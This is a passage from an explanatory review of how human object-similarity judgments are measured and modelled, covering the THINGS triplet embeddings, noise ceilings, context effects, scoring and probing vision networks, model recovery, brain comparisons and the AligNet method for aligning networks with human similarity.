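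The penalty also removes surplus dimensions. If two dimensions have the same entries, a single dimension with entries √2 times as large produces the same similarities. Its penalty is about 1.41 times that of one original dimension, compared with twice for the pair, so the fitting tends to merge them. The researchers then discard the dimensions whose entries have shrunk almost to zero. Zheng and colleagues were left with 49 dimensions. Hebart and colleagues, with more data, fitted the model 72 times from different random starts and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions. Some of these had split off from old ones, such as a mixed dimension that separated into one for plants and one for the colour green.

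Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), replaces each entry with a bell curve, which gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes in advance that an entry is either very close to zero or anywhere in a wide range, because a quality may be irrelevant to an object or apply to it in any degree. SPoSE uses one penalty for both cases. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have an entry confidently above zero. On the same THINGS data, VICE used an average of 44 dimensions, compared with 52 for SPoSE, and more of its dimensions reappeared when fitting began from a different random start (87% compared with 81%). With only 5% of the data, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE still predicted choices well above chance.

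The number of dimensions thus depends partly on the method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy with 35 dimensions as with the 66-dimensional embedding, so neither number can be taken as the exact number of ways people compare objects.

It is easier to interpret the dimensions than to determine how many there are. A person names a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. In *How the mind sees the world* (2020), a commentary on the 49-dimensional embedding, the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber reports that participants labelled most of the dimensions easily and consistently, with names such as "food-related" and "red". Six to eleven dimensions per object, which differed from object to object, were enough to reach 95–99% of the full embedding's performance.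 One researcher alone labelled the 66 dimensions of the later embedding, but that researcher's labels for the first 49 had mostly agreed with the participants' labels.

The task has since yielded similar lists of dimensions for other stimuli. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments of photographed materials, and *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 from 1.3 million judgments of written nouns. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) also extracted non-negative dimensions from 162 vision networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

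A good embedding should predict judgments it wasn't fitted to. On new triplets, SPoSE's most probable answer matched the person's choice 63.7% of the time in 2019 and 64.1% with the larger collection. VICE scored 63.8%. Vectors that other researchers derived mainly from text scored at most 49.3% on the 2019 test.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a harder test on 48 objects, each from a different category. They refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of the 48, then predicted people's judgments of all 17,296 triplets that those objects can form. Accuracy on single judgments fell to 59.2%. But when they pooled the judgments into one similarity for each pair of objects, the predicted and measured similarities correlated at 0.90. An embedding can therefore describe a group's overall similarities well and still often mispredict single judgments.

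SPoSE and VICE describe how people judged a fixed set of pictures. Avitan and Golan point out that these models cannot compute an embedding from the pixels of a new photograph and do not explain how the representation arises. Vision networks can compute embeddings from pixels, and researchers have tested them, and later language models, on the same triplets.

### What counts as a good score

Random guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree, the noise ceiling is well below 100%. To estimate it, Avitan and Golan used 1,000 triplets, each judged by 30 people. They removed one person's answer, took the most common answer among the other 29 and checked whether the two matched. Repeating this for every person and triplet gave an average match rate of 67.8%. Other estimates from THINGS range from 67.3% to 68.9%, but these are biased slightly upward because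 they count each person's own answer toward the majority.

The useful range therefore runs from 33.3% to 67.8%. A model that scores 50% has covered

(50 − 33.3) / (67.8 − 33.3) ≈ 0.48

or 48% of it. By the same calculation, SPoSE's 64.1% is about 89% of the way to the ceiling. A difference of two points between models looks small but makes up about 6% of the range.

The ceiling is an average over triplets on which people agree to very different degrees. Nearly everyone will pick the car as the odd one out among a dog, a cat and a car, but a suit, a flamingo and a car have no obvious odd one out. A model could reach the ceiling by always giving the majority's answer, and its answers would still differ from those of many people on triplets like the second.

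Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. Suppose people choose the car, cat and dog with probabilities 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. A model that gives those same probabilities and one that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 get the same accuracy, because both pick the car. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), compares people's probabilities *p* with the model's *q*. It is 0 for the first model, which matches people exactly, 0.55 for the second, and 0.30 for a model that guesses by giving each answer one chance in three. By this measure, the overconfident model is worse than guessing. This matters to a person overseeing a model, who would want to know which cases people themselves find doubtful. SPoSE and VICE also have low divergences, averaging 0.103 and 0.100, against 0.366 for guessing.

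### Tversky's objection

All of these scores assume that each object has one fixed position in a space, an assumption the psychologist Amos Tversky argued against in 1977. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Their judgments also depended on the other options available. When people were asked which country was most similar to Austria, more chose Sweden than Hungary if the third option was Poland, but more chose Hungary than Sweden if it was Norway. If each country had a fixed position, the third option could not change which of the other two people chose more often.

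The THINGS embeddings do not resolve this objection. The dot product, like distance, is symmetric. The third picture adds pairs to compare but does not change the similarity of the other two. If wine is shown with tomato and milk, the model groups milk with wine only because that pair is more similar. The triplet task is also poorly suited to revealing the problem, because no picture serves as the reference, which would be needed to show asymmetry, and any two pairs are compared in at most one triplet, so their order cannot reverse in another. SPoSE's high score suggests that fixed similarities are a good approximation for random sets of three objects, but it is little evidence about judgments made with a particular purpose or comparison in mind.

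As a remedy, Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986 to keep the space but let the context change how much each dimension counts. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues applied a version of this idea to vision networks in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (April 2026). Their data came from an older experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones. They treated the rejected image as the odd one out and the central image as the context.

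In their model, a pretrained network first turns each image into a vector, and a learned transformation adjusts it in the same way whatever the context. The context image *c* then determines a matrix *A*_c, which enters the similarity of images *i* and *j*:

*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ

If *A*_c is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. Otherwise the matrix strengthens some directions in the space and weakens others. One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. Without a context, the model grouped the two vehicles and removed the dog. With a deer as the context, it grouped the two pictures containing animals and removed the canoe, as the human participant had done.

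The table gives the accuracy of three networks, each in its original form and in a version that researchers had adjusted toward human similarity judgments.

| Network | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
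| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 7 to 10 points over the fixed transformation in every case, including for networks already adjusted to human judgments. These figures come from different pictures and a different task, so they cannot be compared with the 67.8% ceiling for THINGS.

The gain is strong evidence that context matters but weaker evidence that it reshapes the space, because people saw the central image when they chose and the fixed model had no access to it. Born and colleagues do not test a fairer baseline, which would keep every image at a fixed point and remove whichever of the three was least similar to the central one. They acknowledge that their triplets assume the two chosen images resemble each other, which nobody had asked people to judge. Someone might match a deer with a dog because both are animals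 and with a forest because deer live there. The model accounts for Tversky's point about context, but it does not explain asymmetry because its matrix is symmetric.

Researchers can also specify the context in the instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version of the triplet task that tells people whether to judge by perceptual, conceptual or contextual similarity. The THINGS instructions left that choice to each participant, so participants may have judged by different kinds of similarity.

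### Whose similarity

The THINGS embeddings are averages over thousands of people, and an average can hide consistent disagreement. If six people in ten always pair the tomato with the lipstick and the other four always pair it with the rock, a model fitted to all of them would learn probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It would learn the same probabilities if each person chose the lipstick 60% of the time and the rock 40% of the time. In the first case, the model's more probable answer would always be wrong for the four people in the minority.

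Hebart and colleagues have some evidence that such disagreements are common. When they showed some participants the same triplet twice, people repeated their own choice 86.3% of the time, far above the roughly 68% agreement between people. The 86.3% figure is probably too high, because only 16 to 20 triplets separated the two showings and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, it suggests that much of the variation counted as noise in the 67.8% ceiling comes from stable differences between individuals.

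Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that the average is that of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, so the dimensions may reflect biases common in that group. They add that a chef may classify food differently from other people. The same could be true of anyone who oversees a model in a field they know well, since few of the 12,340 workers may make the distinctions that matter most to an expert.

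Some researchers now model individuals. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* proposes a method that finds features shared by everyone while allowing for differences between people. *Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* (2026), a study of 779 people in the United States, found that accounting for these differences improved predictions of odd-one-out choices. In a group of 199, the researchers could measure the differences reliably and relate them to age and gender. For oversight, this means a network at the THINGS ceiling would still disagree with a typical supervisor on about a third of random triplets, and a model of that particular supervisor might do considerably better.

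## Scoring vision networks on human judgments, and testing what the score shows

Unlike the THINGS embeddings, vision networks can process new photographs, so they could predict human judgments that nobody has collected. Researchers have scored many networks on how well they predict human judgments, and the scores depend heavily on how much the researchers adjust a network first.

### Reweighting a network's features

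Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) ran an early large test in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They gathered six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10, with ten ratings per pair. Five of the sets each cover a single category, so these ratings concern finer distinctions than most THINGS triplets do.

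The researchers ran the photographs through four networks that had learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. They recorded each image's activations in the last hidden layer and used the dot product of two images' activations as the network's similarity for that pair. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the network's similarities account for. VGG scored best, but clustering its similarities did not produce the clear groups of animals that appeared in people's ratings.

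They then gave each feature its own weight. If *f*ᵢₖ is the activation of feature *k* for image *i*, the adjusted similarity is

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ

Suppose a network has one feature for being outdoors and one for being an animal, and produces (4, 3) for a dog, (0, 5) for a cat and (5, 0) for a car. With equal weights, the similarity is 20 for dog and car, 15 for dog and cat and 0 for cat and car, so the dog is paired with the car. If the outdoor feature's weight falls to a quarter, the similarity of dog and car drops to 5, while that of dog and cat stays at 15. The network already had the information needed to pair the two animals, but the outdoor feature outweighed it.

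VGG's last hidden layer has 4,096 features and each set has only 7,140 pairs, so freely chosen weights could fit accidents in the ratings. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ (human rating − *s*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ *w*ₖ²

They chose λ by testing on held-back pairs. The table gives *R*² for VGG. The "new pairs" column gives the weights' score on pairs left out of the fitting, though the images in them may have appeared in other pairs that were used. The "new images" column gives their score on images that were not used in the fitting at all.

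| Image set | Unchanged | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On new pairs, reweighting raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.68, close to the reliability of the ratings themselves. On images not used in the fitting, the average was 0.49, so only about two fifths of the gain carried over.

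The weights also transferred badly between kinds of object. Weights fitted to animals gave an *R*² of 0.11 on fruits and 0.02 on furniture, and in every set the unchanged network did better than weights fitted to any other single set. Fitting all six sets together raised the variance explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar success when they fitted five sets and predicted the sixth, though it is puzzling that the score listed for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits themselves.

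A second experiment tested whether the adjusted similarities were useful beyond predicting ratings. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort new images into two, three or four groups, based on either the original or the reweighted similarities. Participants then learned the groups by trial and error, with feedback after each choice. They did better with groups from the reweighted network. Reweighting older, hand-designed image features had the opposite effect, so fitting to human ratings does not guarantee categories that people find natural. The result is modest evidence that human-like similarities make a network's categories easier to learn. That is a small part of understanding a network, and the experiment did not test whether participants could predict or correct its errors.

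### Zero-shot scores and linear probing

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, scored more than 70 networks on the earlier release of 1.46 million THINGS judgments, for which the noise ceiling is 67.2%. They wanted to know whether a network's agreement with people depends on its design, size, training images or training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve).

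Their first measure, the zero-shot score, uses the network's embeddings unchanged. For each triplet it takes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

The two images whose vectors have the highest cosine are paired, and the third is the odd one out. The dog, cat and car vectors above all have length 5, so the cosines are 0.8 for dog and car, 0.6 for dog and cat, and 0 for cat and car. The network's odd one out is therefore the cat, and the network would get no point if the participant had picked the car.

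Their second measure, linear probing, first multiplies every embedding by a matrix *W* fitted to human choices. The similarity becomes the dot product of *Wx*ᵢ and *Wx*ⱼ, and the softmax from the THINGS embeddings turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The fitting looks for the *W* that minimises

−(1/*n*) Σ log p(the pair a person kept together) + λ ‖*W*‖²

where *n* is the number of triplets and ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *W*. A matrix that halves the first number in each embedding would have the same effect as the quarter weight in the earlier example. A full matrix can also mix features, which Peterson and colleagues' separate weights could not do.

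That makes it very flexible. ResNet-50, a common network, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, so *W* has about 4.2 million entries. To check whether a fitted matrix worked on new objects, the researchers split the objects into two groups, one for fitting and one for testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed them. This left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The penalty λ‖*W*‖² keeps the entries small, and the researchers chose its strength separately for each network.

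The table shows some of the results. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy on it is a common measure of how good a vision network is.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-13 | ImageNet labels | 69.9% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
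| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet images, contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | ImageNet images, non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Better classifiers were hardly more human-like, with a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot score across all the networks. The triplet format does not explain this weak correlation, because the correlation was 0.70 on triplets that the researchers built from the category labels of another image collection.

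Architecture also had little effect on the score. Sixteen networks with different architectures but the same training objective all scored between 55.0% and 56.1% after probing, although their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 72% to 81%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the number of parameters did not predict the score either.

The objective had a larger effect. A ResNet-50 had a zero-shot score of 45.8% with one variant of the usual classification objective and 52.8% with another. Among networks that learned without labels, those trained with contrastive methods scored higher than those trained with non-contrastive methods such as SwAV. Contrastive training brings together the embeddings of two altered copies of one photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs, whereas non-contrastive training uses only the matching copies. The title finding of *Extremely coarse learning objectives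 induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) suggests that an objective may not need much detail to align a network with human judgments.

Training data also made a large difference after probing. Networks trained on captioned images, or on billions of labelled images, reached 60% to 61.5%, ahead of all those trained on ImageNet. But networks trained on 400 million captioned images scored about the same as those trained on 6.6 billion, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that still larger collections would close the remaining gap. Because they used networks that other groups had already trained, they could not fully separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective.

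Most networks represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly. On triplets where people could be expected to agree strongly, networks trained on ImageNet made many errors, while those trained on captions or billions of labels made almost none, even without probing. An overseer would probably care more about this difference than about the averages, since a network that fails on obvious cases will surprise people more often.

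The probes also helped beyond the triplet task. In two other collections, people had arranged images on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Applying the matrices, which had been fitted only to THINGS, substantially improved agreement with those arrangements.

Zero-shot scores and probing can rank the same networks differently. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored below the much older AlexNet when both were unchanged, but almost seven points above it after probing. The zero-shot score reflects which images the network's own embeddings place close together, while the probing score reflects how well a linear transformation can recover human similarities from those embeddings. Someone who oversees the network as it stands needs to know the zero-shot score, and a high probing score is only weak evidence about it.

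### Whether the best score identifies the right network

After probing, the top two networks had almost the same score, 61.2%, despite their different designs and training. Avitan and Golan saw this near-tie as a reason to worry that probing hides real differences between networks. When they probed 20 networks on 4.5 million THINGS judgments, several came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

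Researchers often assume that the network with the best predictions has the most human-like representation. Nobody can check this directly with human data, because the true human representation is unknown. Avitan and Golan therefore created artificial data for which they knew the right answer, a method called model recovery:

1. They fitted a matrix *W* to the real judgments for each of the 20 networks. They then set each one's temperature to match human variability.
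2. They picked one of these fitted networks as the source and drew its answers to a new set of triplets at random from its choice probabilities. These answers took the place of human data.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to the synthetic answers from scratch, including the source, which began again from its original embeddings.
4. They tested every network on images held back from the fitting and recorded which predicted the synthetic answers best.

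Each network was the source for 30 samples of triplets, which made 600 simulations for each amount of data. If the usual reasoning were sound, the source would score highest nearly every time.

With a few thousand triplets, the source network, which had produced the answers, scored highest in fewer than 20% of the simulations. With 100,000, a large experiment by ordinary standards, it still scored highest in fewer than half. The rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million training triplets. Picking a network at random would succeed 5% of the time, so probing scores do carry information about the source. But the errors were systematic, and more data did not remove them. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often scored highest when another network had produced the answers. For four of the 20 networks, on average more than one other network predicted the synthetic answers better than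 the source did.

Avitan and Golan tested whether recovery errors arose because networks with more units have larger matrices, which might let them fit anything. They reduced every network to 500 features, so that all the matrices had the same size, but recovery did not improve. Adding ten more networks lowered recovery accuracy to about 70%. Identifying only the source's type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) was an easier task, but accuracy was still only 73.7%.

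To find the causes, the researchers looked for properties of the networks that predicted the source's lead over each rival. One was the shift in geometry, or how much the distances between images changed when *W* was fitted to human judgments. The source's lead was smaller when its own geometry had shifted a lot, and larger when the rival's had. All 20 networks moved toward the geometry of VICE, the stand-in here for human geometry. A likely explanation is that a source that has shifted a lot ends up resembling rivals that started close to VICE. Those rivals would need only a small adjustment to match the source, while the source would have to be shifted the whole way again using the synthetic data.

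The other cause was effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies to an important degree. If λᵢ is the share of the variance along direction *i*, a common formula is

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Effective dimensionality is 4 when four directions have equal variance, but about 1.06 when one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each. Sources with high effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover, perhaps because a representation spread over many directions takes more data to reconstruct. The evidence for both causes is a statistical association across 20 networks. The researchers did not change one property of a network while keeping the rest fixed.

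The form of the penalty also matters. The one that Muttenthaler and colleagues used pulls *W* toward zero, and when it is strong the score can fall below the zero-shot score. Avitan and Golan replaced it with

min over γ of ‖*W* − γ*I*‖² = ‖*W*‖² − (tr *W*)² / *p*

where *I* is the identity matrix, tr *W* is the sum of the diagonal entries and *p* is the number of units. This penalises only departures from a uniform rescaling, so a very strong penalty leaves the network's original geometry intact. For the matrix that halves the first of two numbers, the diagonal entries are 0.5 and 1 and the best γ is 0.75. The new penalty is 0.125, compared with 1.25 for the old one. Recovery stayed below 80% with the improved version.

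A researcher could instead allow less fitting. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility: no fitting, one weight per feature, a matrix that reduces each embedding to ten numbers, and the full matrix. Each step up improved the prediction of real human judgments, but greater flexibility made it harder to identify which network had produced simulated judgments, so no level was best for both purposes. Without any fitting, the networks predicted people much less well. Some flexibility is reasonable, since even a network that processed images as people do might weight its features differently, as two people might.

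None of this is a problem for someone who only wants to predict human choices, and the full matrix is the best option for that. It matters when a ranking is meant to show which network's representations are most like people's. A lead of half a point after probing is poor evidence of that. Before trusting such a ranking, researchers can run a recovery simulation with their own networks and amount of data. Muttenthaler and colleagues' findings about training objectives are better supported than the order of their top networks, because those findings also appeared in the zero-shot scores, which involve no fitting.

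Avitan and Golan recommend choosing triplets on which the candidate networks disagree instead of drawing them at random. They also suggest restricting the fitting to transformations that have some biological justification. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) develops this idea for brain recordings by allowing a model only the kinds of mapping that researchers need to match one animal's brain to another's. Finally, Avitan and Golan suggest building networks whose own representations agree with people's, so that less fitting is necessary.

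The exact recovery rates apply only to these networks and the THINGS task. Real experiments are also harder in one respect, because no existing network is an exact copy of the human representation, whereas the simulations always included the right network among the 20 candidates. If a procedure often misses the right network even under that condition, there is little reason to trust its choice in a real experiment.

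### Predicting the network from the brain

Linear fitting has another weakness, which affects comparisons with both brains and behaviour. When a researcher predicts a neuron's response from a network's activations, the fit can give a weight near zero to any activations that don't help. A network could therefore predict neurons well even if much of its activity corresponds to nothing in the brain.

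Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested for this by reversing the prediction. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes its main results. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations.

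Forward predictivity measures how well a network's units predict the responses of recorded neurons to the same images, and reverse predictivity measures how well the neurons predict the units. The units predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the units less well. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared neurons from one brain with neurons from another. The units that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour, so the unmatched units are a plausible source of responses that people would not expect.

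Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, suggests that networks are less constrained than brains and pick up many brittle features, which work on familiar images but fail on others. Muzellec and Kar found some support for this, since networks trained to withstand images altered to fool them had higher reverse predictivity.

Another possible explanation is that researchers can record only a small sample of neurons and may have missed the ones that would predict the puzzling units. An experiment by a separate group suggests that sampling cannot be the whole explanation. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used the same 168 recording sites in monkey IT and changed only how they trained a ResNet-50. They ranked the directions in one layer by variance and assumed that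 the variance of direction *i* falls off roughly as *i*^(−α), so a larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. They added a penalty to the training objective that pushed α toward a chosen value.

Reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% at the highest values of α. Since the neurons had not changed, the network's own geometry must have contributed to the original gap. But forward predictivity fell, and reverse predictivity kept rising when α went beyond 1, the value that earlier research had reported for visual cortex. Part of the gain may come from the network having fewer dimensions to predict. A network whose units all did the same thing could have excellent reverse predictivity if neurons happened to track that signal, yet be a very poor model of the brain. Kostousov and colleagues therefore also report a combined score, 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), which is low if either the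 forward score *F* or the reverse score *R* is low. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They tested only one kind of network, at one layer, on one set of recordings.

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), also from Kar's laboratory, report in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…* that monkey IT represents an object's location in a way that matches perception, while today's vision networks do not. So even a network that agrees with people about what an object is may not misjudge its location in the same circumstances as they do.

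### Whether large networks converge

If networks became more human-like as they became more capable, the gaps described so far would close without anyone working on them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representation. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the proposed convergence extends to networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, and its endpoint would be a shared statistical model of reality.

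The argument is that each new task or type of data rules out some of the representations a network could use. Many representations would let a network separate cats from cars, but fewer would also let it name breeds, judge distances and match pictures to captions. With enough tasks and types of data, perhaps only one kind of geometry would remain. As evidence that networks do come to share structure, Mineault cites work that matched the representations of a text network and a vision network without using any pictures paired with their descriptions.

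Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are another instance of the same geometry. If so, more capable networks should resemble brains more closely. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) points out that to test this with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, researchers first need to establish whether networks trained on EEG data converge with one another as they improve. If they do not, a growing resemblance between brain data and other networks would be hard to interpret as convergence.

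Some evidence supports the extension to brains. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) says it is established that the activations of trained vision networks map reliably onto the brain's successive stages of visual processing. Mineault also discusses a 2025 study by Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner, who found a small number of dimensions that brains share with networks of different designs. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) presents an unsupervised method for recovering a universal geometry.

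There is evidence that networks are not converging with brains as they improve. According to Mineault, networks explain only about half of the variation in the responses of IT neurons, and this has barely changed in ten years. A 2025 study by Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre found that vision networks with ImageNet accuracy above about 70% were worse at explaining these neurons and agreed less with human judgments. This result and the near-zero correlation that Muttenthaler and colleagues found fit poorly with the idea that better networks become more human-like by default. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues argue that the pattern of alignment across brain regions shows the limits of current models. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers an alternative to universality. An umwelt is the world as a particular kind of creature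 perceives it, so a bat's differs from a bee's.

The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. Mineault suggests that brains and networks share a small core of high-variance dimensions, and that networks also have many more low-variance dimensions of their own. Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the core, while reverse predictivity also counts the units that depend on the networks' own dimensions. This is a conjecture, but it fits what is known about RSA and CKA, whose scores hardly change when a weak signal is missing. If Mineault is right, large networks could keep converging in the respects that most measures emphasise and still differ from people in ways that affect their decisions.

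Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found in 2025 that vision networks' behaviour kept becoming more human-like as training data grew, while their agreement with neural recordings levelled off. The recordings measure representation imperfectly, so this does not prove that the networks were only getting better at imitation. Still, an overseer cannot take increasingly human answers as a sign that the processing behind them is becoming more human too. Because their largest networks scored similarly, Muttenthaler and colleagues had already concluded that substantial gains might require additional human supervision while the representation is being trained.

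## Training networks toward human similarity: AligNet

In November 2025, a team from Google DeepMind, the Max Planck Society and several universities published a way to add such supervision to networks that are already trained. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argue that vision networks miss the coarse levels of human knowledge. People group things at several levels, so a poodle is both a dog and an animal. Networks usually place two breeds of dog close together, but they are much less reliable at grouping dogs with fish, which are also animals but look very different. In ViT-B, a common network trained on ImageNet labels, lizards lay near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

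In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour.

### Repairing coarse structure without losing fine structure

The usual training objectives do little to organise broad categories. A network trained to sort images into 1,000 classes must separate tabby cats from raccoons, but its objective doesn't reward placing tabbies nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Contrastive training has a similar gap, since a group of images already far from all the others can lie almost anywhere without affecting the objective. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to add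 this missing structure with a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS triplets.

A simple fit, much like linear probing, raised agreement with people but scrambled the fine structure. The researchers found each image's nearest neighbour among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, applied the transformation and looked again. Only 12.2% of the images still had the same nearest neighbour. They then added a second goal to the fit and called the result the gLocal transform, for "global" and "local". It minimises

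(1 − α) *L*_global + α *L*_local + λ ‖*W* − *w̄I*‖²

*L*_global is the error in predicting human choices. *L*_local grows when an image's similarities to other images change, with most weight on its close neighbours. α sets the balance between the two. In the last term, *w̄* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*, so the term is the same penalty that Avitan and Golan later used to keep a network near its original geometry.

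The table shows the effect on CLIP ViT-L/14. The third row gives accuracy when a classifier learns each new category from five examples. The anomaly detection score is the chance that the method rates an image from outside a category as more anomalous than one from inside it.

| Measure | Unchanged | Simple fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
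| Nearest neighbour kept | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Learning from five examples | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

gLocal matched human judgments almost as well as the simple fit did, with correlations at most 0.03 lower on three other sets of judgments. A more serious limit was that networks trained only on ImageNet improved on two tests that require broad categories, but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear transformation works only if the network already represents the concepts that people use. AligNet goes further and changes the network's own weights.

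### From human choices to machine labels

AligNet uses the human judgments from THINGS only to build a teacher model, which then produces the training data for the other networks. It doesn't train those networks on the judgments directly because the judgments cover only 1,854 images, and Lampinen and Greff report that powerful networks quickly overfit to so small a set and forget many of their earlier skills.

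The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images paired with text. The researchers left its weights alone and fitted a transformation *x*′ = *Wx* + *b* to the THINGS judgments. A recorded choice does not show whether the person found the triplet easy or nearly picked another image, so they replaced each choice with three probabilities and minimised

(1/*n*) Σ Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the estimated human probability for each of a triplet's three pairs, *q* is the teacher's, and the outer sum runs over the *n* triplets. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the THINGS experiments. The fit raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling that the researchers put at 66.7%. The choices are human data, but the probabilities are already an estimate. Since most THINGS triplets have only one answer, the researchers computed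 the probabilities with a VICE embedding of the same judgments.

Next, the teacher processed 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and a clustering algorithm sorted its representations into 500 groups. The researchers drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one group and a third from another, and labelled them with the teacher's probabilities. These labelled triplets form the AligNet dataset. No person judged any of them. The labels and the choice of which images appear together both depend on the teacher, so both are extrapolated from 1,854 objects.

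In the last step, the researchers trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Training one network on another's outputs is known as distillation. For a batch of *B* triplets, the quantity to minimise is

(1/*B*) Σ Σ *t* log(*t*/*u*) + λ ‖θ* − θ‖²

Here *t* is the teacher's probability for a pair and *u* is the student's. The second term penalizes differences between the student's current weights θ and its original weights θ*, which helps preserve what the student had already learned.

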